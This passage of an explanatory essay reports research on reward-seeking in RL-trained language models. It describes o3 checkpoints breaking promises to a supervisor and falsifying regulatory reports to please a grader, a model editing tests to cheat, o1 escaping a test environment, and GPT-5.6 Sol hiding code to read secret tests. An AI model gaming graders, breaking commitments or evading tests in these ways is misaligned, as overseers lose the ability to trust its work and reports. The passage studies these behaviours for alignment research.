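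Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a model that does what users want and a model that does what the grader rewards behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research distinguished the two by changing the model's beliefs. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

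They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts, about 20 million tokens for each copy. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers programs with single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each side prefers and never show an AI acting on it, so a change in behavior can't be simple copying. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of programs with single quotation marks that the two copies then write, the measure is

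$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

and a positive value means that the model sided with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a capabilities-focused RL run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each checkpoint they made 36 fine-tuned versions, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and some fictional EU laws. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over each of the other three grew between the early and late checkpoints. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four tests they examined most closely, and smaller and less certain on the other two.

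They also tested a conflict with higher stakes than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use one editing tool, and then received a coding task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished. The last column applies the formula above to the published rates.

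| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished changed little. When it believed that the grader was rewarding honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, which shows that it could keep promises very reliably. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave the same pattern.

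The tendency to please the grader is closer to a goal of the model's own than anything in the experiments with PaLM. Nobody put an instruction to please the grader in the prompt, yet the tendency appeared in several kinds of tasks and grew during RL. On its alignment research blog, OpenAI reports a related trend in o3 and newer models, which reasoned more about features of the test or training situation itself as capabilities-focused RL went on.

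RL wasn't the only way to produce the tendency. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader. They told the model to act on the grader's behalf, kept the runs whose last action did so, had the model rewrite its reasoning to remove the instruction, and fine-tuned it on the results. This method is filtered imitation and uses no RL algorithm. On short Python tasks, the fine-tuned model's use of one coding style differed by 81 percentage points depending on whether the grader or users preferred it. Another version of the same model had learned by RL to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Its average gap against all three rivals on that style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

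The supervised version partly undermines the idea that only reward can give a model this kind of disposition. The evidence is limited because OpenAI had already used RL on gpt-oss-120b, and the unmodified model leaned toward pleasing the grader. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that their small amount of supervised training taught surface patterns more than deep preferences. The most important difference may be that they had to design the supervised data to make the model please its grader, while in the o3 run the tendency grew as a side effect of training for something else.

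Their evidence for that growth comes from a single RL run, and the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its RL on automatically checkable tasks. The effect did not appear. Olmo may have had too little RL of the relevant kind, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs effectively. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because their own method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that RL automatically produces reward-seeking.

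### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Differences in training variety could explain why some RL runs produce a tendency to seek reward and others don't. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

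A simple example shows the reasoning. Suppose that a model can succeed at a task either by a trick that works only there or by asking what the grader probably wants. At first the trick is 100 times as common. Each of 200 training updates makes whatever succeeded 5% more probable relative to the alternatives. If all the updates use one task, both strategies grow equally and the trick stays 100 times as common. If the updates are spread evenly over ten tasks, each trick benefits from only 20 of them, but thinking about the grader benefits from all 200. The ratio then shifts by

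$$1.05^{180}\approx6{,}500,$$

so thinking about the grader ends up about 65 times as common as any one trick. (The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the general strategy carries over perfectly between tasks.)

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a more careful toy model, reaches the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out much rarer and still dominate if the training is varied enough. On a log-log plot of initial rarity against training variety, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains the intuition without mathematics, noting that patterns of thought that apply widely get reinforced in more situations.

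Builders often add variety to training to remove tricks that work in only one place. Variety should do that, but it won't remove a strategy that succeeds wherever there is a grader. The results from o3 and Olmo 3 don't test this prediction properly, because the two models differ in far more than the variety of their training. A proper test would keep the model and the amount of computing fixed and change only the number of environments.

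### The same loop around a current model

ReAct's loop of thoughts, actions and observations is still in use, but developers now use RL to train some of the models in it to use tools. In February 2025, OpenAI announced deep research, a system that browses the web and writes reports, and said it had trained the model by RL on tasks requiring a browser and Python. Two months later, when it announced o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI said it had used RL to teach both models how and when to use tools. This is RL on acting, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from general RL.

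Anthropic also trains its models by RL. According to Højmark and colleagues, the company's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early snapshots of the model speculating about what a grader would check. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes where it had written nothing about one.

The four readings of "no reinforcement learning on the language model" can be true or false of a ReAct loop depending on the model in it, even if the developer writes the same prompt each time and trains nothing. All four were true with PaLM and a prompt that nobody had selected for its results. Only the weakest was true with text-davinci-003, because OpenAI had used PPO on general requests but hadn't rewarded the model for acting. None is true of a web-browsing loop whose model learned to browse through RL.

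RL had already rewarded o3 for choosing a tool, reading the result and trying again, and those habits are most of what it needs to use a tool it never trained on, such as a particular company's inventory database. A developer could still correctly say that there was no RL for that acting task, if the task means using that one database. This weakest reading of "no reinforcement learning" was informative about PaLM because nobody had rewarded it for anything similar, but it is much less informative about a model with a long history of RL on other tools.

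For the same reason, people can't use the 2022 systems to support the argument that AIs are just tools today. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs behave more like agents as companies train them to be more effective. One example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix a broken test. OpenAI had trained o1 by RL, so the example is relevant to current models in a way it wouldn't have been to PaLM.

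In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ReAct loop. Højmark and colleagues report that the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct setup. Because the models ran in the same kind of loop, the loop alone can't explain why this one cheated more. RL is an obvious possible cause, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also more capable than many of the models METR had tested before. That could also explain the difference, since finding a way to read hidden tests takes skill as well as a tendency to cheat.
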